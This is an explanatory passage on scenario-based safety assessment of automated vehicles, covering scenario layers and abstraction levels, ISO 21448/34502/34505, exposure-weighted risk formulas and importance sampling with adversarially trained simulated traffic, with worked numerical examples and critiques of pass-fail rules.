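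In a presentation of the method, Form (2018) describes the system as operating only on motorways and similar roads, at speeds up to 130 km/h, including in traffic jams and during lane changes. Starting from this use case, engineers gather existing knowledge and recorded data, process them into a database of scenarios, assess the system against the scenarios, and assemble the results into a safety argument. The method saves time by skipping uneventful driving, such as hours spent following a lorry.

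To describe scenarios consistently, the project divided the surroundings into layers, which the software company Synopsys summarises. The examples below are invented.

| Layer | Motorway cut-in | Warehouse aisle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Road | Two lanes, gentle left bend | Aisle 3 m wide, smooth concrete |
| 2. Traffic infrastructure | Speed limit sign, crash barrier | Shelving, painted walkway |
| 3. Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | Narrowed lanes at roadworks | Pallet left in the aisle |
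| 4. Moving objects | The car that cuts in, a lorry behind | A person, another robot |
| 5. Environment | Rain at dusk | Dim lighting, dust |
| 6. Digital information | Map data, a warning from another car | Position report from a badge |

The layers affect one another. For example, rain (layer 5) reduces grip on the road (layer 1). An early version of the model had five layers, and researchers later added digital information.

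The model helps engineers notice what they have left out and lets them change one layer while keeping the others fixed. For example, they can repeat a cut-in at roadworks or in fog. The model does not show which of the many possible combinations are worth testing.

### One cut-in at three levels

People developing an automated vehicle need the same scenario described in different ways. Experts discussing hazards want ordinary language, designers need measurable limits, and a simulator needs an exact value for every quantity. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) showed that these needs conflict and proposed three levels of description, one for each.

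A functional scenario describes the event in words from an agreed vocabulary. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters, each with a range of values and, optionally, a probability distribution. It can also include conditions that link the parameters. A concrete scenario fixes every parameter at one value. A computer or a test driver can run a scenario only at this level.

Menzel and colleagues use the example of a car following a truck round a bend. At the logical level, the word "follows" becomes the condition that the truck is further along the lane than the car, and the bend becomes a range of radii. They note that a real description would need many more parameters, such as the truck's size, weight and engine power.

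The motorway cut-in goes through the same steps. The numbers are invented.

| Level | Description of the cut-in |
|---|---|
| Functional | The ego vehicle drives in the left lane of a straight, dry, two-lane motorway. A slower car moves from the right lane into the space ahead of it. |
| Logical | Ego speed 80 to 130 km/h; gap 5 to 60 m; closing speed 0 to 50 km/h; lane change lasts 2 to 8 s. Condition: the other car travels at 60 km/h or more. |
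| Concrete | Ego speed 120 km/h; gap 20 m; closing speed 36 km/h; lane change lasts 4 s. |

In the concrete scenario, the ego vehicle approaches the other car at 10 m/s. If the system takes half a second to react after the car enters the lane, 15 m of the gap remain. To match the other car's speed within that distance, the ego vehicle must brake at 10² / (2 × 15), or about 3.3 m/s², which is firm but manageable. With a gap of 12 m, only 7 m remain and the required deceleration rises to 7.1 m/s², close to the limit of good tyres on a dry road. With a gap of 5 m, the ego vehicle has no distance left when it starts to brake.

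A single logical scenario therefore contains easy, difficult and impossible cases, and a tester has to decide which to run. Menzel and colleagues mention several ways to pick values, such as dividing a range into classes within which engineers expect similar behaviour and testing one value from each, or testing the values at the edges. Both methods are systematic, but Menzel and colleagues point out that neither includes a way to determine how much testing is enough.

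*Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) defines *C*(*L*) as the set of all concrete scenarios that engineers can derive from a logical scenario *L*. The set is infinite if any parameter is continuous.

### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

Engineers can fix the value of a parameter only if they have thought of it. ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), deals with hazards they may not have thought of, in systems where no part has failed. It appeared as a preliminary specification in 2019 and as a full standard in 2022. ISO (2022) traces these hazards to an inadequate specification or to sensors and software that perform too poorly to meet it.

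An insufficiency can go unnoticed until a triggering condition exposes it. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) quotes the standard, which defines a triggering condition as a "specific condition of a scenario that serves as an initiator" for a system reaction that contributes to hazardous behaviour. Engineers call a condition a potential triggering condition until someone shows that it has this effect.

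*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a cruise control system whose radar has too narrow a field of view. The radar works well on a straight road, but on a bend it detects a slower car ahead late, so the system reacts late. Whether anyone is hurt then depends on the rest of the traffic.

Such a condition can be very specific. Suppose the radar covers 6 degrees on either side of straight ahead. On a bend with a radius of 500 m, it cannot detect a car in the same lane more than about 105 m away. On a bend with a radius of 250 m, that distance falls to about 52 m. The slow car and the bend are both ordinary, and the radar meets its specification throughout.

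The standard sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether engineers know about them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour in the system.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, describe what developers must do about hazardous scenarios. Developers must evaluate the risk of the known ones (area 2) and modify the system until that risk is acceptable. For the unknown ones (area 3), they must show by statistical testing that the remaining risk is low enough. Before release, they must also plan how to monitor the system in service, since new hazards may be discovered then.

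The earlier case of the car towing a boat, which the perception software fails to recognise, lies in area 3 until a tester discovers it. It then moves to area 2, and to area 1 once the developers have retrained the software and shown that it handles the case. For a car with better perception, the same case might have been in area 4 from the start, so the areas have to be worked out again for each system.

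Diagrams of the four areas usually show area 3 shrinking as work proceeds, but Reichenbächer and colleagues stress that an area's size represents the number of scenarios, not the risk. Removing a thousand very rare events may reduce the risk less than fixing one failure that happens every winter morning. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, notes that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk but none for determining how many hazardous scenarios exist or how probable they are. The four areas are much more useful for recording what engineers have found than for estimating what is still missing.

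### Building a catalogue

Developers draw scenarios from expert knowledge, crash records and recorded driving, and most catalogues combine all three. ISO's later guidance lists further sources, such as drone footage, experience from development and artificial variation of parameters.

Experts can describe events that nobody has recorded. With an agreed vocabulary, they can also generate many functional scenarios by swapping terms, for example replacing a straight road with a bend, or a car with a lorry. But experts overlook things, as Stolte and colleagues found in their hazard analysis of the driverless maintenance truck.

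The Japanese carmakers try to reduce this risk by starting from physics. They divide driving into perception, decision and operation, and ask what could disturb each. Light, radio waves and infrared beams can each fail to return a clear signal in known ways. Other road users can occupy only a limited number of positions around a car, and only certain forces can push it off its path. Rain appears in the catalogue twice because it weakens sensor signals and reduces tyre grip. Their association then uses German, American and Japanese accident data to check for significant omissions.

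METI's *New International Standard Issued for the Scenario-Based Safety Evaluation Framework* (2022), a statement by Japan's industry ministry, overstates this approach's coverage by saying that it derives scenarios "without omission". The headings may well be complete, since any driving error must involve perceiving, deciding or operating. But the entries under each heading include only mechanisms that somebody has recognised, and the ways a neural network can misread a clear image are harder to list than the ways rain scatters a laser beam.

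Crash records show which events have hurt people. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) sets out a plan for sorting reports from automated vehicles into types. Its analysts begin with the causes of disengagements in California, which companies report when a test car's automation hands over control or the driver takes it. They then plan to classify the situations that precede crashes, measure how often each occurs and how much harm it does, and set priorities accordingly. Reports from automated vehicles are especially useful because ordinary crash records mainly reflect human weaknesses, such as drink and distraction, and may include nothing comparable to a camera failing to detect a white lorry against a bright sky.

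Recorded driving supplies the ordinary variations and realistic parameter values. Reichenbächer and colleagues explain how software can extract a cut-in from signals that production cars already record. In their example, a car overtakes the ego vehicle on the left, moves into its lane and slows down. The overtaking car later speeds up and moves out again to pass the car in front.

The software first assigns every vehicle one action along the lane and one across it at each moment, such as "decelerate" and "change lane to the right". A vehicle counts as in the new lane once its centre crosses the marking. A pattern search can then find every recording in which a car changes into the ego lane and immediately brakes. The software fits a curve to each action, such as a polynomial with six coefficients, to recover the numerical detail. The result is compact enough to transmit from the car, and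 other software can turn it into a simulation.

Reichenbächer and colleagues argue that cameras fixed beside a few roads cannot provide a representative sample, so the data should come from customers' cars. Those cars can store and transmit only limited data, and collecting it raises privacy concerns. The best way to represent correlations between parameters was still an open question in their project. These correlations matter because ISO 21448 requires engineers to consider whether a triggering condition is more likely in some scenarios than in others. For example, spray that blinds a camera is most common on wet roads, where braking also takes longer.

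The Japanese carmakers object that the coverage of catalogues like that of PEGASUS, which sort accumulated traffic and accident data, depends on how much data the project has collected. They add that public recordings are mostly images and trajectories, which often do not show why a sensor made an error. Their own method still takes its parameter ranges from recorded traffic, so in practice the approaches have converged.

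### From catalogue to test case: ISO 34502 and ISO 34505

ISO 34502, published in November 2022, turned this work into a standard procedure for motorways. Japan proposed it, using results from a national research project called SAKURA. In METI's summary, developers first set a safety target, such as outperforming a competent driver. They then set the range of situations to test and use factors that could lead to danger, such as a short gap, to identify the critical scenarios within it. They run the tests and compare the results with the target. If the system falls short, they revise it and start again.

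ISO (2022) defines a critical scenario broadly, as one that includes at least one risk factor, meaning anything that makes harm more likely or more severe. METI describes critical scenarios more narrowly, as events that require immediate action.

ISO 34502 starts from the traffic situation, while other standards start from the system. ISO compares this to using a fault tree alongside FMEA, since each method reveals problems that the other misses. Starting from the situation lets a regulator apply one catalogue to every manufacturer's car. But the analysis considers only general physical limits, such as a sensor's field of view, and leaves out the weaknesses of a particular neural network. Engineers would have to analyse the system itself to find a case like the boat on its trailer.

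The Japanese carmakers also restrict their evaluation to situations in which a risk has already materialised. If the vehicle ahead is carrying a load that looks likely to fall, they regard the decision to hang back as a matter for competition between manufacturers, and do not test it uniformly. This makes tests easier to compare, but it leaves out anticipation, which can matter most to safe driving. A warehouse robot that slows down before every gap in the shelving would get no credit for it in a test that begins when a person steps out.

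ISO 34505 followed in June 2025 and covers the step from a scenario to a test case. ISO (2025) requires a test case to have an identifier, an objective, inputs, steps, a platform (such as a simulator or a test track) and expected results. Before testing, engineers rank scenarios by criteria such as:

- criticality, for which one possible measure combines the expected time to collision with the speed difference on impact;
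- complexity, which rises with the number of factors that can vary, from road layout to weather;
- exposure, or how often the scenario occurs in real driving.

Engineers have to estimate exposure for a set of concrete scenarios, such as all cut-ins with gaps between 15 and 25 m, rather than for a single one. The gap is a continuous quantity, so the probability of meeting a gap of exactly 20 m is zero.

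After each test, engineers check whether the test they ran was the one they specified. In the concrete cut-in above, a cautious system might detect the other car drifting towards the line and slow down early, so that the gap is 26 m instead of 20 m when the car enters the lane. The system has done well, but the test has not shown that it can handle a gap of 20 m. Engineers must also check whether the simulation was valid and whether the tests they ran cover the operational design domain.

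### Databases and description languages

A scenario database lets developers reuse scenarios and regulators compare systems on the same scenarios. PEGASUS built one for its motorway chauffeur, and the SAKURA project did similar groundwork in Japan. StreetWise, from the Dutch research organisation TNO, uses pattern recognition to find logical scenarios in recorded driving. Safety Pool, run from the University of Warwick, collects scenarios that organisations can share. The number of entries is a poor guide to a database's quality, because ten thousand recordings of nearly the same cut-in add little to the first hundred.

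Sharing also requires a common file format. ISO 34505 requires a well-defined one, so that software can check a scenario for errors, and names OpenSCENARIO XML as an example. The industry body ASAM maintains this format and released version 1.0 in 2020. A file sets the starting positions and speeds, then lists actions with the conditions that trigger them. In the cut-in, for example, the other car might begin a four-second lane change when the ego vehicle is 25 m behind. A separate file describes the road. The format suits concrete scenarios. In 2022, ASAM added a second language for more abstract ones, in which an engineer can state constraints and software finds values that satisfy them.

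Scenic, which Daniel Fremont and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a probabilistic programming language for describing scenarios. An engineer can write a short program that places a car in the next lane, draws the gap and closing speed from chosen distributions, and requires that no two vehicles overlap at the start. Each run produces a different concrete scenario. The first version described only still scenes, which the researchers used to generate images for training and testing a car detector. A later version added behaviour over time. A Scenic program is close to a logical scenario that a computer can sample directly, whereas an OpenSCENARIO XML file is closer to a description of a single concrete scenario.

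### Ten billion cut-ins

These languages make it easy to produce more tests than anyone can run. Suppose engineers describe the cut-in with ten parameters: ego speed, gap, closing speed, duration of the lane change, how hard the other car brakes afterwards, its width, the distance to a lorry behind, road curvature, road grip and rain intensity. If they try ten values of each, they get 10¹⁰ (10 billion) concrete scenarios. At one second per simulation, running them all would take about 317 years.

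A thousand computers would finish in about four months, but the developers would have to repeat the work for every new version of the software. An eleventh parameter, such as the type of trailer, would multiply the time by ten. These estimates cover only one functional scenario in the catalogue.

The grid is also coarse, because ten evenly spaced gaps between 5 and 60 m are about 6 m apart. In the worked example, moving from a gap of about 17 m to the next test at about 11 m raises the necessary braking from about 4 to about 8 m/s². A system that can brake at only 5 m/s² in the rain would pass the first test and fail the second, and engineers would know only that the limit lay somewhere between the two. The tests would entirely miss a failure confined to a narrow band of values, such as a radar reflection that appears only between 13 and 15 m. At this scale, even simulation cannot run every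 scenario, although ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* presents extensive virtual testing as the solution because running them all in real life is impossible.

Many of the 10 billion tests would waste time because the gap is long or the closing speed is close to zero. Developers can concentrate on the rest by weighting scenarios by exposure, using software to search for failures, or covering every pair of parameter values instead of every combination.

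## Weighting scenarios by how often they occur, since 2016

Simulation gives engineers a crash rate for the tests they chose to run. To convert this into a crash rate on the road, they also need to know how often the vehicle will meet each situation. Since 2016, researchers have developed ways to estimate these frequencies from recorded driving, and to test mostly dangerous situations without overestimating the crash rate on the road.

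### The risk formula

Let λ(*k*) be the number of times per hour that the vehicle meets scenario type *k*, such as a cut-in, and let *x* stand for the parameters, such as gap and closing speed. The risk per hour is

*R* = Σ λ(*k*) ∫ *c*(*x*) *s*(*x*) *p*(*x* | *k*) d*x*

where the sum covers every scenario type in the operational design domain. The density *p*(*x* | *k*) describes how common each combination of parameters is among scenarios of type *k*, *c*(*x*) is the probability of a crash, and *s*(*x*) is its severity. If *s*(*x*) is the probability that a crash injures somebody, *R* is the expected number of injury crashes per hour. Setting *s*(*x*) to 1 gives the number of crashes. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, describe the same calculation in words and recommend it partly because most people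 already understand the idea of risk.

Suppose a car meets a lorry pulling out ahead of it once in 100 hours, and crashes with probability 0.00001 each time. This adds 1 crash per 10 million hours. Suppose it also meets a driver coming the wrong way once in 100,000 hours, and crashes with probability 0.05 each time. This adds 5 crashes per 10 million hours, so the rarer scenario causes five times as many crashes. A tester who ran both scenarios equally often and counted crashes would overestimate the difference, and conclude that wrong-way drivers were 5,000 times as big a problem.

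ISO 26262's integrity levels are a rough version of this formula. De Gelder (2022) points out in *Safety assessment of automated vehicles using real-world driving scenarios* that one step on any of the standard's three scales corresponds to about a factor of ten. Adding the ratings is therefore like multiplying the quantities behind them. The thesis replaces the ratings with measurements. Controllability, for example, becomes the probability of injury with a driver ready to take over, divided by the probability without one.

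### Frequencies from recorded driving

Engineers can estimate λ(*k*) by counting scenarios in recorded driving. De Gelder used 63 hours of recordings of 20 drivers who each drove a 50 km route six times. Software found 297 cut-ins, or 4.7 per hour, and 1,300 cases of the car ahead braking, or 20.6 per hour.

The density is harder to estimate, because the recordings contain only some of the possible combinations of parameters. De Gelder uses kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on each recorded scenario and averages them:

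*p*(*x*) = (1 / (*N h*^*d*)) Σ *K*((*x* − *x*ᵢ) / *h*)

Here *N* is the number of recordings, *x*ᵢ is one of them, *d* is the number of parameters, *K* is the bell curve, and *h* is the curve's width, called the bandwidth. To draw a new scenario, the software picks a recording at random and shifts its parameters by random amounts of about *h*.

The bandwidth has a large effect on the estimated density of rare situations. Suppose there are only two recorded gaps, 18 m and 24 m. With a bandwidth of 2 m, the density is 0.074 per metre at a gap of 20 m and about 0.00003 at 10 m. Doubling the bandwidth leaves the density at 20 m almost unchanged but multiplies the density at 10 m by about 200. De Gelder chooses the bandwidth by leaving out each recording in turn and checking how well the others predict it.

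Sometimes testers want scenarios from only part of the density, such as cut-ins at exactly 120 km/h. Filtering random samples does not work because speed is continuous, so a sample almost never matches an exact value. In *Constrained Sampling from a Kernel Density Estimator to Generate Scenarios*, De Gelder, Cator and colleagues (2021) instead give more weight to recordings close to the constraint. The software picks a recording according to these weights and varies only the values the constraint does not fix. They applied the method to 99,840 five-second speed recordings from American motorways. By fixing the first and last speeds, they could generate realistic speed profiles of braking or accelerating cars from the same density.

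De Gelder's thesis uses the calculation to find the risk of injury with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. In the simulations, a modelled driver takes over after a warning. The thesis measures severity as the probability of at least a moderate injury, which depends on the change of speed in the crash. For cut-ins, the calculated risk is one such injury per 57,000 hours.

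The crash rate behind this figure is implausibly high. The simulated car crashed in about 0.2% of cut-ins, which at 4.7 cut-ins per hour means a crash every 109 hours, or roughly every 6,400 miles at the average speed of the recordings. American drivers have one reported crash about every 530,000 miles. Most of the simulated crashes were mild, and drivers do not report every minor crash, but that can hardly explain a gap this large. De Gelder used deliberately simple models and notes that a real assessment would need evidence of the simulation's accuracy. The density may also account for part of the gap, since smoothing 297 cut-ins can create dangerous ones that no driver would attempt.

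A later paper, *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk* (2025), suggests how large this second error could be. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp took 2,916 cut-ins from drone recordings of German motorways and described each by four parameters: the two cars' speeds, the distance between them and the sideways speed of the lane change. They estimated the probability density of these parameters with kernels and with a normalizing flow, a neural network that stretches and bends a simple bell-shaped distribution until it fits the data. They then simulated a model driver in cut-ins drawn from each density, and repeated the whole procedure 50 times for each of several amounts of data.

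With more than 30% of the data, the flow predicted unseen cut-ins clearly better than kernels did. For the most extreme cut-ins, kernels did better with up to 40% of the data, and the two were about equal with more. The estimated probability of a collision was about 40 times higher with kernels. Kernels may put too much probability on extreme cut-ins, or the flow too little, but de Gelder and colleagues had no true value to compare with. If a safety limit lies between the two estimates, whether the car passes depends on the curve-fitting method.

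### A pass-fail rule based on exposure

MUSICC, a British project, built a trial database of scenarios for approving automated vehicles. For this database, Myers and Saigol (2020), in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, proposed a rule that turns a tolerable risk per hour into a tolerable failure rate per test. If a regulator accepts at most *T* events of a given severity or worse per hour from any one functional scenario, the acceptable share of failed tests is

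*a*(*k*) = *T* / λ(*k*).

Suppose *T* is one serious injury per 10 million hours. For cut-ins, which occur 4.7 times per hour, the limit is about 2 serious injuries per 100 million tests. For a scenario that occurs once in 1,000 hours, the limit is 1 serious injury in 10,000 tests. If there are no failures, it takes about 140 million tests for the cut-in and 30,000 for the rare scenario to show with 95% confidence that the car meets these limits, so common scenarios are the hardest to prove safe.

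Within each functional scenario, testers must sample concrete scenarios according to how often they really occur, but they can run more tests of the functional scenarios they expect to be demanding. Counting events of a given severity *or worse* prevents a car that is failing for driving too close from improving its score by crashing instead.

Even a large number of tests may not show whether a car meets a limit on its failure rate. In an example from Myers and Saigol, the limit is 1 in 10 million and the car runs 10 million tests. A car exactly at the limit would have no failures 37% of the time and two or more 26% of the time, so neither result proves that a car is better or worse than the limit. (Myers and Saigol give 18% instead of 26%, but that is the probability of exactly two failures.) Regulators therefore have to decide whether manufacturers must prove that a car is safe or whether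 it passes until somebody proves otherwise.

Splitting a scenario into narrower ones loosens the rule, as it does with exposure ratings in ISO 26262. If cut-ins were split into ten kinds, each occurring a tenth as often, the vehicle would be allowed to fail ten times as often per encounter with each kind, so the total permitted risk would rise tenfold. The remedy is to set one overall limit and divide it among the scenarios, as Warg and colleagues do with their budget for harm.

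### Importance sampling

Testers would prefer to run mostly dangerous scenarios and correct for it afterwards. Let *I*(*x*) be 1 if the car crashes in scenario *x* and 0 if it does not. The probability of a crash is

*P* = ∫ *I*(*x*) *p*(*x*) d*x*.

Plain sampling draws *n* scenarios from *p* and estimates the crash probability *P* as the share that end in a crash. The estimate's relative error, its standard error divided by *P*, is √((1 − *P*) / (*n P*)). If *P* is 0.0001, an error of 10% requires about a million runs, of which only about 100 end in a crash.

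Importance sampling draws the scenarios from another density, *q*, called the proposal, which favours dangerous ones. Multiplying and dividing by *q* leaves the integral unchanged:

*P* = ∫ *I*(*x*) [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)] *q*(*x*) d*x*.

Each crash therefore counts as *w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*) crashes, where *w*(*x*) is the scenario weight. If the proposal makes a cut-in 1,000 times more common than it is on the road, a crash in that cut-in counts as a thousandth of a crash.

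Suppose the crashes fill a region of total probability 0.0001, and a proposal puts half its samples in that region, spread in the same proportions as *p*. Each sample there has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002. If 53 of 100 runs end in a crash, the estimate is 53 × 0.0002 / 100, or 0.000106. The relative error is 1/√*n* for *n* runs, so reaching 10% takes about 100 runs instead of a million.

A proposal distribution that put all its samples in the region where the car crashes would need only one run, because every run would return exactly the crash probability *P*. Building it requires already knowing *P* and where the car crashes, so engineers start with a guess or a batch of plain tests. De Gelder runs 10,000 plain tests, selects the 200 in which the cars came closest to colliding, and draws the next 10,000 tests from a kernel density built around those 200.

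### When the proposal misses a failure

The formula is correct only if *q* is above zero wherever a crash can happen. Suppose the region has two parts: cut-ins with short gaps, with a probability of 0.00006, and cars towing boats that the perception software fails to recognise, with a probability of 0.00004. An engineer who knows only about the short gaps puts half the samples there and none on cars towing boats.

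After 100 runs, the estimate will be close to 0.00006, with a calculated error of about 10%, but the true value is 0.0001. The engineer can't detect the mistake from the results and becomes more confident in the wrong number with more runs.

Giving boats a tiny share of the proposal satisfies the formula and makes the estimates correct on average, but it hardly helps because almost every individual estimate is still wrong. If one sample in a million is a boat, its weight is 40. Most test campaigns of 10,000 runs will not include a boat, so their estimates will be too low. About one in a hundred will include a single boat, which alone adds 0.004 to the estimate, 40 times the true value.

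A common precaution is to draw some samples, say a tenth, from the ordinary density *p*, which keeps every weight at or below 10. Drawing one boat would still take 250,000 runs on average, so this limits how much an unknown failure can distort the estimate but does little to help find it.

De Gelder's results include a similar case. When the simulated car approached a slower one, the estimated crash probability was 0.000000103, and its standard error was almost the same size. This happens when nearly the whole estimate comes from a single crash. De Gelder warns that the real risk could be ten times lower, but with so little evidence it could also be higher.

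### Lane changes in Michigan

In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) applied importance sampling to cut-ins recorded in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Cars with cameras had captured 403,581 lane changes ahead of them. In about 174,000, the other car was slower, and the researchers used these to model its speed, the gap between the cars, and the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed). They simulated a car with adaptive cruise control and emergency braking modelled on a 2011 Volvo.

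They found the proposal with the cross-entropy method. The computer simulates a batch of lane changes, picks out the crashes and weights each one by *p*/*q*. It then moves the centre of the proposal to the weighted average of those crashes and repeats the process. For crashes, each batch contained 500 lane changes.

The table compares the distances necessary to estimate each rate to within 20%, at 80% confidence.

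| Event | Ordinary driving (miles) | Weighted simulation (miles) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict (the cars come too close) | 45,300 | 16.4 | 2,770 |
| Crash | 47.1 million | 4,020 | 11,700 |
| Moderate or worse injury | 47.0 million | 2,530 | 18,600 |

Weighting accounts for only part of these savings. For conflicts, 364 weighted simulations replaced 5,900 plain ones, a factor of 16. The rest came from skipping the 7.6 miles of driving between one such lane change and the next, as any scenario-based method would. Weighting helps more with rarer events. Zhao and colleagues checked that weighted and plain simulation converged on the same rates. The main limitation is that each test has only three random quantities and one other car, which keeps its speed whatever the automated car does.

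### Training the surrounding traffic

In real traffic, many vehicles make decisions all the time, and the weight of a drive is the product of the weights of all these decisions. This product quickly becomes very large or very small. If a proposal makes each of 100 decisions slightly less likely than in real life, so that each has a weight of 1.1, the drive has a weight of about 14,000. If each decision has a weight of 0.9, the drive has a weight of about 0.00003. The few drives with the largest weights then dominate the estimate.

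Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) found in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* that this problem largely disappears if the simulator changes very few decisions. Nearly all the surrounding cars behave naturally, with a weight of 1, and occasionally one makes a dangerous move. If drivers have a 0.0001 probability of cutting in at a certain moment and the simulator raises this to 0.1, the weight for that decision is 0.001, and the weight for the whole drive stays close to that.

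In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network by trial and error to decide when simulated traffic should behave dangerously. The network sets the probability that the most threatening nearby car makes a dangerous move, and is rewarded in training for reducing the variance of the crash estimate. Ordinary reinforcement learning fails at this because crashes are so rare that almost all the training data carry no useful signal. "Dense" learning removes the moments when no crash is near and joins up the rest, which in simulated motorway driving meant skipping more than 99% of time steps.

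The next table gives the number of drives necessary to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car, motorway test track | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 |

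In the track tests, a real Lincoln running the open-source driving software Autoware drove on empty tracks in Michigan while a computer simulated traffic around it. The virtual cars reacted to the Lincoln's movements, and it could collide with them without damage.

The simulated motorway results are the better supported. Feng and colleagues checked the 400 m case against 234 million drives in ordinary simulated traffic, and the weighted crash rate matched the ordinary one within the precision of the comparison. Those drives produced only about 37 crashes, so the check could have missed an error of perhaps a quarter. The trained traffic also worked on a second driving model without retraining, with a similar reduction in the testing needed.

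The track results call for more caution. Nobody could drive 25 million ordinary tests to check them, and a margin of error calculated from 156 drives can be far too small if those drives did not include the crashes with the largest weights. The simulated motorway of the same length, 4 km, needed thousands of weighted drives. The tests also varied only the road and the moving vehicles, not the weather or light.

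Feng and colleagues also ran into the problem of missed failures in practice. In one version, the network collected its own training data. Although the crash rate rose during training, an apparent sign of progress, tests in the finished traffic underestimated the car's true crash rate. They corrected this by collecting the data under a policy that stayed fixed as the network learned. They could recognise the error because they had an independent estimate from ordinary traffic. Developers use importance sampling because such an estimate is usually impractical to obtain.

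In follow-up work, *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses dense reinforcement learning to adapt the test environment, while *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites dense learning as a way to expose failures. The second use is less demanding because a search for failures needs weights only if it is also used to estimate a crash rate.

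### Objections to the weights

Crashes happen at the extremes of the density, where recordings are fewest. More simulation does not solve this. In the comparison of kernels and flows, most of the uncertainty came from the density, and little came from random variation between simulation runs. Defenders can reply that kernel estimates are cautious when data are scarce, because the bandwidth widens and the estimated risk rises. They can also use the estimates only to compare two versions of a car, since both are assessed with the same density. This is a safer use of the estimates, but if one version fails at short gaps and the other at high speeds, which one looks better still depends on the density.

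Myers and Saigol suggest measuring milder events, such as driving too close, when serious ones are too rare to count. They rely on a rule of thumb from workplace safety that minor and major accidents rise and fall together. This is doubtful for perception failures, because a car that fails to detect a pedestrian may still keep a safe distance from everything it does detect.

A second difficulty is that parameters depend on one another, so multiplying their separate frequencies can give the wrong frequency for a combination. Cut-ins with both a short gap and a high closing speed are rarer than the product if drivers avoid that combination, and more common if a few reckless drivers cause most of the short gaps and most of the high closing speeds. Choosing parameters that are closer to independent can help. Zhao and colleagues found that gap and time to collision were nearly independent at a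 given speed, so gap and closing speed were not.

De Gelder, Hof and colleagues (2022), in *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric for Scenario-Based Assessment*, propose a more general approach. They describe each scenario with many numbers, such as a car's speed at successive moments, and use singular value decomposition to find the few combinations of these numbers that explain most of the variation. They then fit a single kernel density to these combinations, without assuming that they are independent. The compression may lose rare but dangerous details, because it keeps what varies most between recordings, which may not be what causes crashes.

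Other drivers also react to the automated car. People cut in more often in front of a car that leaves long gaps, so cut-in rates from human driving may be too low for it. Feng's simulated traffic partly addresses this, because the other cars respond every tenth of a second, so the encounter rate results from the simulation and doesn't have to be assumed. However, the simulated drivers were trained on recordings of human traffic, and people may treat a driverless car differently once they learn that it always gives way.

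Frequencies also change with time and place. De Gelder tested the common assumption that scenarios occur at a constant average rate, and the data clearly contradicted it for all three scenario types. The recordings came from one route, in daylight and good weather, so De Gelder concludes that engineers must reconsider the estimates if the car will drive in other conditions. Feng's research group collects traffic data at intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit and plans to equip more intersections, according to CCAT's *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* (2023), but two neighbouring cities are also a narrow sample.

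With this formula, engineers can account for some of these changes without running new simulations. If cut-ins are twice as frequent in a new city, they double λ(*k*). If the mix of gaps differs, they can reweight the old results, because each simulated cut-in has the same outcome in either city. This works only for situations that the old tests included, so results from a city without trams cannot be reweighted to cover trams.

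### Average risk or a pass in every scenario

The deeper dispute is whether good performance in one scenario can make up for bad performance in another. Under a positive risk balance, an automated vehicle must cause fewer injuries and deaths overall than a modern car with a human driver. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, instead requires, as Op den Camp and de Gelder quote it, that the system not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A car could meet the first standard and fail the second by avoiding thousands of ordinary crashes while regularly causing one kind that any attentive driver would avoid.

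The main argument for averaging is that it measures the harm people will actually suffer. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022), which also uses importance sampling, adds that an overall probability of danger lets developers compare a car with human drivers and rank alternative designs. Zhao and colleagues object to judging cars by their worst case because this ignores how often that case occurs. They also object to fixed lists of tests because manufacturers can tune a car to pass them.

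Myers and Saigol object to requiring a car to match a reference driver in every scenario. The regulator would have to write and verify its own driving algorithm, and manufacturers might have to copy its decisions. A car that kept a longer following distance than the reference driver could be much safer overall and still do worse in a few scenarios, such as when someone cuts into the gap.

One reason to require a pass in every foreseeable scenario is fairness, since a good average does little for the people injured by a predictable fault. Another is that a pass does not depend on a density that could be wrong by a factor of 40. But the rule still depends partly on frequencies, because somebody has to decide how rare a scenario must be before it stops being foreseeable. Op den Camp and de Gelder would use traffic statistics for this. They think the other half of the rule, which collisions a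 competent driver could have prevented, still needs research.

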